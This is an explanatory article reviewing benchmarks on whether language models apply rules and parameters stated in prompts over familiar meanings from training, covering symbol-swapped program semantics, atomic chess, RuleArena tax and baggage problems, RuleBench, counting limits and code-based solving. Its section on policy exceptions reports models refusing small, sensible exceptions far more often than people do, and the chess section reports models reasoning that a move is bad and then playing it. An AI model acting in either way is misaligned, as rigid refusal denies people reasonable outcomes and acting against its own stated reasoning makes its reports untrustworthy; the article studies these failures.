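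On the short programs, new symbols reduced accuracy by a median of 32 percentage points, compared with 19 for swapped symbols. This appears to contradict PLSemanticsBench, but the swap directly affects only one of the five faults. Division by zero now looks like multiplication by zero, so a model that reads "3045 * 0" in the usual way misses the fault. The swap leaves "break", "continue", the remainder operator and variable declarations unchanged.

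A model that ignored the swap completely but was otherwise perfect could therefore still get up to five of the six kinds of program right, or 83%. The three strongest models scored close to this:

| Model | Standard | New symbols | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 99% | 98% | 77% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, step by step | 99% | 72% | 81% |

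The models' scores fell by 18 to 22 points, slightly more than the roughly 16 points they would lose by ignoring the swap. Misread comparisons may explain the extra loss. If a model reads "less than" as "greater than", it may conclude that a faulty line never runs.

The types of error also suggest interference from training. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell when symbols were swapped, and that two of these three models most often failed by calling a faulty program valid. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B is the clearest example of interference. It lost one point with entirely new symbols and 22 with swapped ones, although swapping changed far fewer symbols.

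The study requires models to cite the exact rule, which makes some of them look less capable of applying the rules than they are. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B correctly identified the remainder by zero but was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

### How notation and length affect override

PLSemanticsBench expresses the same semantics for each program in two notations. K describes a computation in fairly large steps, and small-step semantics breaks it into smaller ones. Three models failed a test of invariance to notation, because their accuracy on the swapped programs changed with the notation used. QwQ-32B got 71% of these programs right with K and 7% with small-step rules. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B fell from 21% to 3%, but o3-mini rose from 41% to 63%.

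A difference in notation might explain some of this. In the K version, the rule for addition uses "+Int" for the operation to carry out, which looks slightly different from the plus sign in a program. The small-step version uses ordinary arithmetic signs both in the program and in the calculation that defines them. After the swap, a single rule can contain a minus sign with its new meaning and a plus sign with its old one, and a model has to distinguish the two uses.

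A policy that gives a familiar term such as "income" a special meaning should not also use the word in its everyday sense inside the definition. A new term such as "countable income" may work better, because most of the models handled new symbols better than familiar symbols with new meanings.

Success on a short case doesn't guarantee success on a long one. The benchmark's other two sets consist of programs that a language model translated from C++ and programs that a random generator produced. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse as they became longer and more complex (these figures are for K):

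| Source of programs | Median length | Standard | New symbols | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by people | 19 lines | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Translated by a model | 106 lines | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| Random generator | 794 lines | 69% | 49% | 26% |

The drop in performance caused by the conflict, measured as before, grows from zero to 6 points and then to 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro can override the familiar meanings, but does so less reliably over a long task.

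Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy could have fallen to 26% even if it usually remembered the swap. The median program in the longest set runs for 190 steps. If an error in any step made the result wrong, an error rate of one in 140 steps would be enough to reduce accuracy to about 26%. Thimmaiah and colleagues also measured the average share of variables a model got right in each program. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% right in the standard version, 85% with new symbols and 53% with swapped symbols. It still got many values right with swapped symbols, but its score was 32 points lower than with new symbols, a larger drop than the all-or-nothing score suggests.

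Another task asks for the sequence of rules needed to execute a single statement. Working step by step, GPT-4o-mini got 57% of these sequences right in the standard version and 46% with swapped symbols, whereas its accuracy on final values had fallen from 78% to 2%. The tasks differ in length, so they are only loosely comparable, but the classifier LPG showed a similar gap between citing a rule and acting on it.

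The hardest task requires the model to write out the full record of a program's execution, including every rule applied and every intermediate value. Only four of the 11 models produced any correct records. With small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 32% of the short programs in the standard version and 35% in the swapped version. Since the swap did not lower its score, its failures probably come more from the length of the record than from its prior from training.

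### Atomic chess

Newer models still have trouble with a changed rule when it conflicts with a familiar plan. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a chess variant with the usual board, pieces and move notation. In this variant, a capture also blows up the adjacent pieces, so a move that wins a valuable piece in ordinary chess may destroy the player's own position.

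The researchers chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Half came from ordinary games and half from atomic games. The models chose a move in each position under both sets of rules, and the researchers measured how many percentage points each choice took off the player's chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under atomic rules.

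When the researchers removed the atomic rule from the prompt, the models performed much worse. Deletion is easier to interpret here than in the compliance audits, because a model without the rule can be expected to play ordinary chess and so blunder in these positions. The models must therefore have been using the rule in many of the positions, though imperfectly.

Selecting the positions was essential, as it was with the households between the two income limits. The effect of the prior was no longer visible in a comparison without the selection. This also makes it less likely that the models were simply bad at atomic chess, since a general weakness should have appeared in ordinary positions too.

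The ratio of losses still measures the prior's influence imprecisely. Every selected position contains a trap for players who think in terms of ordinary chess, but not necessarily a comparable trap under ordinary rules. A single mistake may therefore cause a larger loss in atomic chess, so a higher average loss need not mean more frequent mistakes. The share of atomic positions in which a model plays the best ordinary move would measure the prior's influence more directly.

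Co and Konuganti read the models' reasoning and repeatedly found an error they call *unpropagated refutation*, in which the model works out that a move is bad under atomic rules and then plays it anyway. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* reports this error even when the system prompt, the part of the input that carries the operator's instructions, contains the rule word for word. Someone who read only the analysis of that move would conclude that the model had applied the rule. Similarly, a caseworker's assistant could correctly state that an income is above the limit and then approve the application.

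### Replacing a fact and reasoning from it

Some of these experiments only replace a fact the model learned in training, while others also require it to combine the new fact with others it learned. If π is redefined as 462, the model can give its first digit from the new value alone. To find the circumference of a circle with a diameter of 2, it must also use the formula it learned, π times the diameter, which now gives 924. A model that ignores the redefinition answers about 6.28, and one that discards the formula along with the old value cannot answer.

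PLSemanticsBench tests replacement almost exclusively, because the prompt contains a complete set of rules and the model needs little from memory beyond arithmetic and the notation. Atomic chess requires much more combination, because the model has to remember how each piece moves and work out how the new rule affects familiar ideas. For example, a defended piece is often safe in ordinary chess because the defender can recapture, but in atomic chess the explosion from the capture can also remove a defender standing next to the piece.

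A wrong move in atomic chess can have at least two causes. The model may have applied the ordinary rule, or it may have applied the new one but missed a consequence. Training a model to give more weight to the prompt might help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, which requires better reasoning.

In practice, most written rules also require a model to combine the prompt with what it learned in training. A prompt that states a new income limit for food assistance may not explain what counts as income or how to count the people in a household, so the model has to take some of that from training. If it ignored everything it had learned about food assistance because one figure had changed, it would also make mistakes.

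Combination makes the required verdict harder to determine, because someone has to decide how far the change extends. Redefining π could mean that circles now have different circumferences, or only that the symbol stands for another number. Redefine mostly avoids this problem by asking simple questions. A test that goes further should state what remains true and include some questions that the new premise does not affect, which serve the same purpose as forbidden flips in a sensitivity check.

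### Model size, reasoning and training

Size alone does not predict how well a model overrides its prior. In PLSemanticsBench, increasing the size of the DeepSeek-Qwen models from 14 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised their accuracy on swapped programs from 2% to 21% with K, but only from 2% to 3% with small-step rules. DeepSeek-Llama-70B, more than twice as large, got 2% with both. These results do not fully match those from Redefine, but they also do not support a general claim that larger models are better at overriding their priors.

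Step-by-step reasoning helps much more with unfamiliar rules than with conflicting ones. Four models in the benchmark reason at length only when prompted to. With K, prompting them to do so raised their accuracy with new symbols from 8–14% to 38–56%, but their accuracy with swapped symbols stayed between 2% and 8%. Writing out the steps does not correct the mistake if a model treats plus as addition at every step.

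Models trained specifically to reason before answering have more mixed results. They include the four with the highest swapped scores (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, QwQ-32B and o3-mini), but also the DeepSeek models with some of the lowest. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, by Co and Konuganti, found that more reasoning reduced the loss under the changed rules but did not close the gap with ordinary chess.

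With K, QwQ-32B scored 71% on swapped programs and DeepSeek-Qwen-32B scored 21%, but with small-step rules they scored only 7% and 3%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, may explain QwQ-32B's advantage with K. QwQ-32B's developers emphasise their use of it, while the DeepSeek models in this study are *distilled*, meaning that they learned from the output of a larger model. However, the models come from different developers and differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

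Reinforcement learning could even strengthen a prior. If every training problem uses the ordinary meaning of plus, a model earns the same reward whether it follows the definition in the prompt or the one it has already learned. The training may still improve general reasoning, which could help with new rules, but it gives the model no direct practice in following a prompt that contradicts the prior.

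*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) presents examples of models that fall back on remembered knowledge after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of tasks). The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a central rule in an ordinary problem, replace it with a plausible but false one, and write a new solution based on that rule. In the published examples, the fine-tuned models used the familiar rule instead of the new one. Because the examples illustrate failures, they do not show how common such failures are or whether fine-tuning caused them. Researchers could test for causation by giving each model the same altered problems before and after fine-tuning.

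The method also makes large test sets easy to produce, but the same model writes the altered problem and the solution, and its prior may affect both. If it reverts to the ordinary rule halfway through, the test will mark a model wrong for following the stated rule. PLSemanticsBench avoids this problem by running every program through an interpreter that follows the altered rules.

Altered problems could also serve as training material. If the same problem appears once with the ordinary rule and once with a changed one, and the model is rewarded for the answer that the stated rule requires, a model that always applies the ordinary rule will get one of the two wrong. SingGuard's developers already train their content classifier in a similar way. The altered problems used for training would have to differ from those used for testing, because a model that has often seen plus and minus swapped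 could learn that swap without getting better at following other new rules.

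## Rules with numbers and many clauses

A model's verdict can fail to track a parameter even when no prior from training conflicts with the rule. If a rule has many clauses, the model may miss the one that contains the parameter, apply a similar clause with a different parameter, or miscalculate.

A model can confuse similar clauses and apply the wrong one. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the National Basketball Association (NBA), which sets a salary cap for its teams, with exceptions that let them sign certain players. The correct exception limited a player's first-year salary to 5.678% of the cap, or about $8.0 million. The model instead used an exception for teams in a different financial position, with a limit of 9.12%, or about $12.8 million. Changing the 5.678% would not change this model's verdict, even though the model was applying a written rule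 with a stated value. A sensitivity check alone could not distinguish it from a model that used no rule.

### How RuleArena builds and scores problems

The RuleArena test set has 816 problems based on 95 real rules: 10 on American Airlines' baggage fees, 54 on NBA transactions and 31 on US income tax. The rules are in the prompt, which can reach 20,000 tokens, and the model has to work out which rules apply.

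For baggage and tax, the researchers generated random passengers and taxpayers and wrote scripts that calculate the correct amounts. People who knew the NBA's rules wrote the basketball problems by hand and listed the rules relevant to each. Problems get harder as passengers check more bags, taxpayers need more forms, or more teams and players take part in a deal.

Three measures describe the steps. *Recall* is the share of the relevant rules that the model applied, *precision* is the share of the applied rules that were relevant, and *application correctness* is the share of the applied rules that the model worked out correctly. Suppose a problem needs ten rules, and a model applies eight of them and no others, but miscalculates one. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 100% and its application correctness is 87.5%, but its total is almost certainly wrong.

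These are the 2024 results for two of the six models, without a worked example in the prompt:

| Problems | Model | Recall | Application correctness | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, easiest | GPT-4o | 61.6% | 86.2% | 2% |
| Baggage, easiest | o1-preview | 88.8% | 96.8% | 54% |
| Baggage, hardest | GPT-4o | 54.8% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Baggage, hardest | o1-preview | 85.5% | 95.8% | 21% |
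| Tax, easiest | GPT-4o | 100% | 96.5% | 42% |
| Tax, easiest | o1-preview | 100% | 99.2% | 72% |
| Tax, hardest | GPT-4o | 90.8% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Tax, hardest | o1-preview | 97.6% | 91.4% | 19% |
| NBA, easiest | GPT-4o | 44.6% | not measured | 40% |
| NBA, easiest | o1-preview | 50.2% | not measured | 44% |

On the easiest tax problems, GPT-4o missed no rules and applied 96.5% of them correctly, but fewer than half of its final answers were right. Small error rates compound over many steps, as in the long program traces. If each of 24 independent steps has a 96.5% chance of being right, all 24 will be right about 42% of the time.

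The NBA results don't follow this pattern, because the answer to most of those problems is a verdict rather than an amount. A model can correctly classify a deal as allowed after checking only half of the relevant rules, or none of them.

The step-level measures also have weaknesses. GPT-4o read each response and recorded which rules it used. Every model had a precision of 100% on baggage and tax at every level of difficulty, but this may partly be an artefact, because GPT-4o filled in a form based on the correct calculation for these problems, which left little room to record an irrelevant rule. NBA recall is probably too low. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the list GPT-4o worked from omits some rules that the annotators considered relevant, so these count as missed even if the model uses them.

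### Which rules models miss

Models mostly missed rules that apply only in certain situations, such as the fees for oversized bags. In the baggage problems, they most often missed the rule that a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher fee. Average recall per rule was 90% for tax, 72% for baggage and 31% for the NBA.

The rules that models applied incorrectly were mostly those that combine two or more earlier results. Precision was low for NBA rules with close substitutes, such as the salary exceptions above.

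A worked example in the prompt helped more with baggage problems than with NBA ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the easiest baggage problems rose from 2% to 32%. In the NBA problems, no model applied a provision on players over 38 until given an example, after which they applied it in 35% of the problems that needed it. Recall also rose from zero to 23% for a rule on how certain free agents count towards a team's salary, but the rule was relevant in only a fifth of the cases where the models applied it.

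Irrelevant rules also caused errors. Zhou and colleagues added tax forms filled with zeros to the easiest tax problems, so the rules for those forms could not affect the answer. Accuracy fell considerably for every model. Adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference, so prompt length was not the main cause.

RuleArena also rewrote its tables as "if-then" sentences, which amounts to an invariance test. The paper concludes that this had little effect on accuracy, which is true for the baggage problems. On the easiest tax problems, though, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% for Llama-3.1-405B, from 10% to 1% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 42% to 33% for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed about the same. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so GPT-4o's drop could be due to chance, but the other two probably are not.

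### More recent scores

Newer models do much better on the tax problems. Averaged over the three levels, o1-preview got about 40% right in 2024. Xiao and Cai gave the same 300 problems to three current models, which answered once each and without tools:

| Model | Correct by the original answers | Correct by the revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 (80%) | 261 (87%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 (70%) | 224 (75%) |
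| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (65%) | 220 (73%) |

The revision was necessary because the script that calculated the answers had missed a clause. One line of the tax form requires the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the script kept the negative result. In one problem it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers. Across the three models, 61 responses that had been marked wrong were re-marked as right, and 48 of them had explicitly applied the missing clause.

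The baggage problems remain difficult, at least when chosen to be hard. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 of them. The best model, o3, got 38% right when it answered directly. Some totals marked wrong may be defensible, because the original task has no rule for choosing among possible bag allocations. Xiao and Cai note that telling models to choose the cheapest allocation would resolve the ambiguity but also change the task.

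### Diagnosing an error from its size

When a rule produces an amount, the size of an error can show which step failed. In one baggage problem, a bag weighed 98 pounds and measured 64 inches in total, so it was too heavy (a $200 fee) and too large (a $30 fee). The model charged $230 on top of the checking fee. The extra $30 matches the oversize fee, which it should have left out. In a tax problem, a model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. No $20 amount appears in the calculation, so this looks like an arithmetic error.

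Changing a fee makes the diagnosis more reliable. Let *b* be the checking fee, *w* the overweight fee and *s* the oversize fee. The total is:

T = b + max(w, s)

The fee for a first checked bag is $100 in another example from Zhou and colleagues, so the total for the bag above would be $100 + $200 = $300. Now suppose the airline raises the oversize fee from $30 to $240. The oversize fee becomes the higher of the two, and the total must rise by $40 to $340. These are the totals that different errors would produce:

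| What the model does | Oversize fee $30 | Oversize fee $240 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | $300 | $340 | +$40 |
| Adds both fees | $330 | $540 | +$210 |
| Misses the overweight fee | $130 | $340 | +$210 |
| Leaves out the checking fee | $200 | $240 | +$40 |
| Uses a $100 fee meant for lighter bags | $200 | $340 | +$140 |
| Keeps using $30 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The total changes in the right direction for four of the five faulty models, but by the right amount for only one of them, and that model's total is wrong both before and after the change. Two other faulty models have the right total after the change. Checking both totals identifies every error, which no single column does.

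Some changes to a fee should have no effect on the total. Raising the oversize fee from $30 to $50 leaves the total at $300, because the overweight fee is still higher. A model that adds both fees would raise its total by $20.

The size of errors can also reveal a faulty scoring program. SARA, a set of US tax problems within LegalBench, asks for an amount in dollars. LegalBench's scoring program deletes decimal points, so it read one model's answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713, a hundred times too large. After Xiao and Cai fixed this fault and another affecting answers of zero, the same three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

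The program also accepts answers within about 10% of the correct amount, which is too wide a margin to test whether a model used the stated parameters. If the overweight fee rose by $20, the correct total would go from $300 to $320, and a model that ignored the increase and answered $300 would still pass.

### Whether answers move by the right amount

RuleArena keeps its fees and tax rates fixed, but its scripts would make it easy to test whether a model's answers change correctly when those numbers change. A tester could change a fee in both the prompt and the script, then rerun the script to recalculate every correct answer.

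As the oversize fee is raised from zero to $400, the correct total stays at $300 until the fee reaches $200, then rises by a dollar for every extra dollar. If a model adds both fees, its total rises steadily from the start, and if it ignores the oversize fee, its total never changes. If the total starts rising when the oversize fee reaches $100, the model is using the wrong overweight fee.

Xiao and Cai ran a related experiment with bankruptcy problems, but they changed an intermediate result supplied in the prompt, not a parameter of the rule. The problems come from OpenExempt, which asks how much of a person's property the law protects from creditors. Its prompts supply the results of some steps, and some of these results are too low because they count an exemption once when a couple can claim it twice. For example, if both members of a couple can claim a $4,450 exemption, they can protect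 all of their $8,200 car. A model that treats $4,450 as the maximum leaves $3,750 unprotected, unless another exemption covers it.

The researchers asked for the smallest total value that must remain unprotected in each of 69 problems:

| Model | Original intermediate amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 correct | 68 correct | 69 correct |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 correct | 68 correct | 69 correct |
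| Gemma 4 31B | 65 correct | 64 correct | 69 correct |

All three models could work out the answer from the rule and the facts alone, but the incorrect amounts often misled Haiku 5.5. In 19 of the problems, treating the original amounts as upper limits would change the answer. Haiku 5.5 got 16 of these wrong, but only five of its answers matched the amount those limits imply, so consistent use of the amounts as limits explains less than a third of these errors. GPT-6 Luna got three of the 19 wrong, and all three answers matched the amount implied by the limits. Each problem had only one response per condition, so random variation could explain the smaller differences between columns.

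#### Choices under a stated utility function

Economic choices also allow a tester to check direction and amount separately. A *utility function* assigns a value to each outcome, and a prompt can state one and ask for the choice with the highest average value. A common form is:

u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

Here *x* is an amount of money and *γ* (gamma) is the degree of risk aversion. When γ is 1, the formula is replaced by the logarithm of *x*. Suppose the choice is between a certain payment and a gamble with equal chances of $400 and $100. The certain payment that is exactly as good as the gamble, called the *certainty equivalent*, falls as γ rises:

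| γ | Certainty equivalent | Correct choice if the certain payment is $210 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 | gamble |
| 0.5 | $225 | gamble |
| 1 | $200 | certain payment |
| 2 | $160 | certain payment |

For γ = 0.5, the calculation averages the square roots of 400 and 100, which are 20 and 10, and squares the result to get 15² = 225.

A model that takes the certain payment whenever the prompt mentions risk aversion gets three of these four choices right. It fails at γ = 0.5, where a slightly risk-averse person should still gamble. Asking for the certainty equivalent would be more informative. Answers of $250, $245, $240 and $235 would change in the right direction but by far too little, perhaps because the model responds to the idea of risk aversion without using the formula.

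A discount rate works the same way. At 5% a year, $1,000 a year from now is worth about $952 today, so waiting is better than taking $930 now. At 10%, it is worth about $909, so taking the $930 is better.

### One applicable rule among irrelevant ones

RuleArena's problems require many rules at once, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed to find a rule or failed to apply it. RuleBench, a test set from Sun and colleagues, is simpler because only one rule applies to each question. The prompt contains either no rule or the applicable rule with zero, two or 30 irrelevant ones. The questions cover family relationships, harmful content, criminal charges, science and mathematics.

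The applicable rule usually improved accuracy a great deal, and irrelevant rules usually took away part of the gain. In the counterfactual condition, the researchers replaced the rule's conclusion with a random wrong one, and the model had to give that answer. These are the results for questions about family relationships, such as how two people in a short story are related:

| Model | True rule alone | True rule and two others | False rule alone | False rule and two others |
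|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 65% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 63% | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 64% | 99% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 40% | 40% | 6% |

A model could score high with one rule without checking whether the rule applied, by copying the only conclusion in the prompt. With three rules, a model that copied a conclusion at random would be right about a third of the time if the conclusions differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 36%, not far above that rate. GPT-4o scored 6%, far below it. As in the test with swapped chess pieces, this suggests that the model fell back on the ordinary answer, which here is the real relationship in the story.

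On questions about harmful content, GPT-4o followed a false rule only 8% of the time when it was given alone, but 68% of the time when there were two other rules. GPT-4 Turbo also improved, from 13% to 78%. Adding irrelevant rules therefore doesn't always make a model less likely to follow the relevant one. The researchers discarded replies that looked like refusals, so the percentages may be based on somewhat different sets of questions.

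Sun and colleagues separated the causes of failure by having models choose a rule and then apply it. Choosing an irrelevant rule is a *triggering error*, and reaching the wrong conclusion from the right rule is an *execution error*. Triggering errors were common for family relationships and criminal charges, where the rules have long conditions. Harmful content and everyday reasoning, where the conditions are simple but the rules' conclusions were false, often produced execution errors. Because this analysis used only counterfactual rules, many of the execution errors may be failures to override prior knowledge, which would not occur with ordinary rules.

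The models in RuleBench are old, but newer test sets still separate these steps. *RuleTrek* (2026) scores rule identification, deduction and the final decision separately for 11 recent models that can search files of rules. *RuleWeaver* (2026) puts 200 rules in the prompt and reports consistently low scores on exceptions. It switches off reasoning modes where possible, so its scores may understate what the models can do. It also measures recall by the rule numbers a model cites, but as with LPG, citing a rule doesn't prove that the model used it.

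### Exact counting over long inputs

Many rules depend on a count, such as the number of late payments in a year. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested the simplest case by asking more than 100 model variants how many times a symbol appears in a list. The rule is to add one for every symbol, so errors can't come from background knowledge or from choosing the wrong clause. Dai and Fan lengthened the list until each model could no longer count it reliably.

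Every model could count accurately only up to a limit far below the length of text it can accept, although newer models often had higher limits. Models were almost perfect up to that limit and then gave answers that were often far off, typically round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and soon began to answer 60, whatever the true count. If every step had a small, independent chance of error, accuracy would have declined gradually instead.

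When a list is too long for a model to handle accurately, the model may appear not to apply a threshold because it has miscalculated, as in the monthly income example. If it answers 500 for every long list, its verdict will not change when a rule's maximum moves from 300 to 400, because 500 exceeds both.

Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions of the same models, but their limits were only slightly higher and sometimes lower. Changing the symbol or the separator moved the limit for several models, which is a failure of invariance. GPT-5.4-mini counted much worse when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the same time.

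Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited supply of internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, rather than by applying a general rule. Their measurements inside Gemma 3 support this, because a signal that followed the count closely disappeared when the answers became wrong. Their wider claim, that models don't reliably follow rules in general, goes beyond this evidence. A second task, counting matching records in a nested structure, produced a similar collapse, but both tasks require an exact tally over a long input, whereas a rule such as an income limit requires only one comparison.

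### Handing the calculation to code

A short program can count any list exactly and do the arithmetic in a fee or tax rule, so the model only has to translate the rule and the facts into code. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on the easiest baggage problems, giving the models one worked example in the prompt. Accuracy was higher when the models wrote Python programs than when they answered in the ordinary way, rising from 32% to 44% for GPT-4o, from 19% to 42% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 17% to 34% for Llama-3.1-70B. More than half of each model's program-based answers were still wrong, because some programs left out a rule or encoded it incorrectly.

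Dou and colleagues tested newer models with Prolog, a language in which a program lists facts and rules and a solver derives the answer. They used difficult baggage and tax problems, and gave some prompts examples of finished programs:

| Model | Baggage, direct answer | Baggage, program | Baggage, program with examples | Tax, direct answer | Tax, program | Tax, program with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
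| o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 15.9% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

Code without examples did not reliably help. Programs were less accurate than direct answers for three of these four models on baggage, but more accurate for three on tax. The tax figures are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way because they come from only 35 problems.

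The large gains on baggage came when models wrote programs after seeing example programs. The airline's policy was the same in every problem, so the examples may have contained much of the fee schedule, and a model could have copied it and changed only the passenger's details. If a fee rose in the policy but not in the examples, a model that copied them would calculate the old total even if its arithmetic was correct. Testers who change a parameter should also update any worked examples in the prompt.

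When the solver does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors are in the translation. The researchers examined the problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. For tax programs without examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, and 35% were wrong rules. For baggage, 75% were numerical errors, including wrong thresholds and miscounted bags.

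Parameters are easier to test when the model writes the policy as code. A tester can find a fee in the program and compare it with the policy, and can run the program with a thousand different fees without calling the model again. These runs test only the program, though. To find out whether the model uses a new fee, the tester has to change the policy in the prompt and have the model write the program again.

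Even a full sweep can miss a fault in a program. Xiao and Cai found one in a reference solution in DeonticBench. The law in that problem exempts $2,000 for the taxpayer, Alice, and $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, so it still returns the correct total of $4,000. If the exemption rose to $3,000, the total would still be correct, because the correct and faulty calculations both double the exemption. Changing the case to a taxpayer with no dependents would expose the fault, because the program would give her no exemption.

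## Rigid rule-following compared with human judgement

In the tests described so far, the right verdict is the one the rule requires. People who apply rules don't always think that verdict is right. For example, someone who asks a friend to spend no more than $10 on flour for a birthday cake would probably still want the flour if it cost $10.01.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared how often people and models make exceptions to a stated policy. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions that violate it. In one scenario, flour costs between $10.01 and $25, but the spending limit is $10. In another, a customer who orders a pizza lives between 10.01 and 25 miles from a shop that delivers only within 10 miles. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to one randomly chosen version of each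 scenario, so about 50 people judged each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions.

| Policy | Violation | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | Flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone up ahead has fainted | 83.3% |
| Food stamps today only for incomes up to $150 a month | Income is $151 | 79.1% |
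| Accept returned shirts only in original condition | Shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver within 10 miles | Customer is 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver within 10 miles | Customer is 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The models refused almost every time in many versions, including the one with flour at $10.01. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

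These counts make the gap look more uniform than it is. The researchers asked some models the same question up to 1,000 times, so even a small difference from people could be statistically significant. A model that always refuses is 92 percentage points stricter than people on flour at $10.01, but only 9 points stricter on a delivery 25 miles away. The gap averaged 42.6 points for GPT-4o and 37.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash across all the versions. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its figures may not describe current models.

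### Why flat refusal rates are ambiguous

The models are too strict by the study's standard, which is human judgement, but they follow the policy as written. A limit of $10 requires the same refusal at $10.01 and at $25, so applying the rule faithfully would produce a refusal rate that stays flat as the price rises above the limit.

The study can't show that the models applied the limit at all, however. It changes the case and never the rule, and every case violates the policy. A model that answered "no" to every question would produce the same flat line. Adding flour at $9.99 and a second limit of $12 would distinguish the possibilities:

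| How the model decides | $9.99, limit $10 | $10.01, limit $10 | $25, limit $10 | $10.01, limit $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Applies the limit literally | buy | refuse | refuse | buy |
| Allows small overruns | buy | buy | refuse | buy |

The study covers only the two middle columns of verdicts, and the top two rows are identical in those columns. The models' explanations usually cited the policy, which makes blanket refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

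A model whose refusals first fell and then rose as the overrun grew would satisfy neither standard. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues report a pattern like this for the Claude models in the shirt scenario, but the versions of that scenario differ in how the shirt arrived (ripped in half, folded, slightly torn, torn, rumpled or fraying), not in the size of an overrun. A model could reasonably decide that a folded shirt is still in its original condition. It could even decide the same about a shirt that arrived torn, since the customer never had it in any other condition. The pattern is therefore not good evidence of inconsistency.

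Human refusals declined less steadily than the study's charts suggest. The researchers expected refusals to fall from each version of a scenario to the next. Where they didn't, the researchers sorted the versions by how often people refused them, so the steady decline in the charts partly results from the sorting. Of the six scenarios that vary a number, only the flour scenario kept its numerical order. People refused a paper handed in half an hour late more often than one handed in four and a half hours late, although with about 50 answers each this may be chance. The overall tendency is still clear, with a correlation of 0.77 between the intended and final orders.

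People also disagreed with one another. 59.6% approved the delivery at 10.01 miles and 40.4% refused it. The researchers measure how close a model's refusal rate is to the human rate, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would be off by about 40 points. A model that approved a random 60% of these orders would match people almost perfectly, but it would treat identical customers differently. A company would probably prefer the model that always gave the majority's answer.

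The yes-or-no format also leaves out the option of ringing the friend, which many people would do in the shop. GPT-4o suggested something close to this when it refused to buy the flour and recommended telling the friend about the price. But models may not ask often even when they can. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents made few requests for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear.

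### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, often using H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains, Hart thought a general word has a settled core of meaning and a *penumbra* of disputed cases. A car is in the core, so an official should apply the rule. Bicycles and roller skates are in the penumbra, so the official has to consider something besides the word itself, such as the rule's purpose. Judges who follow *textualism* start from the ordinary meaning of the words, but *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether this method is as neutral as it appears.

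Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 that a rule's purpose matters even in the core of its meaning. In his example, local people want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first man has broken the letter of the rule, although the second is the kind of person it was meant to keep out.

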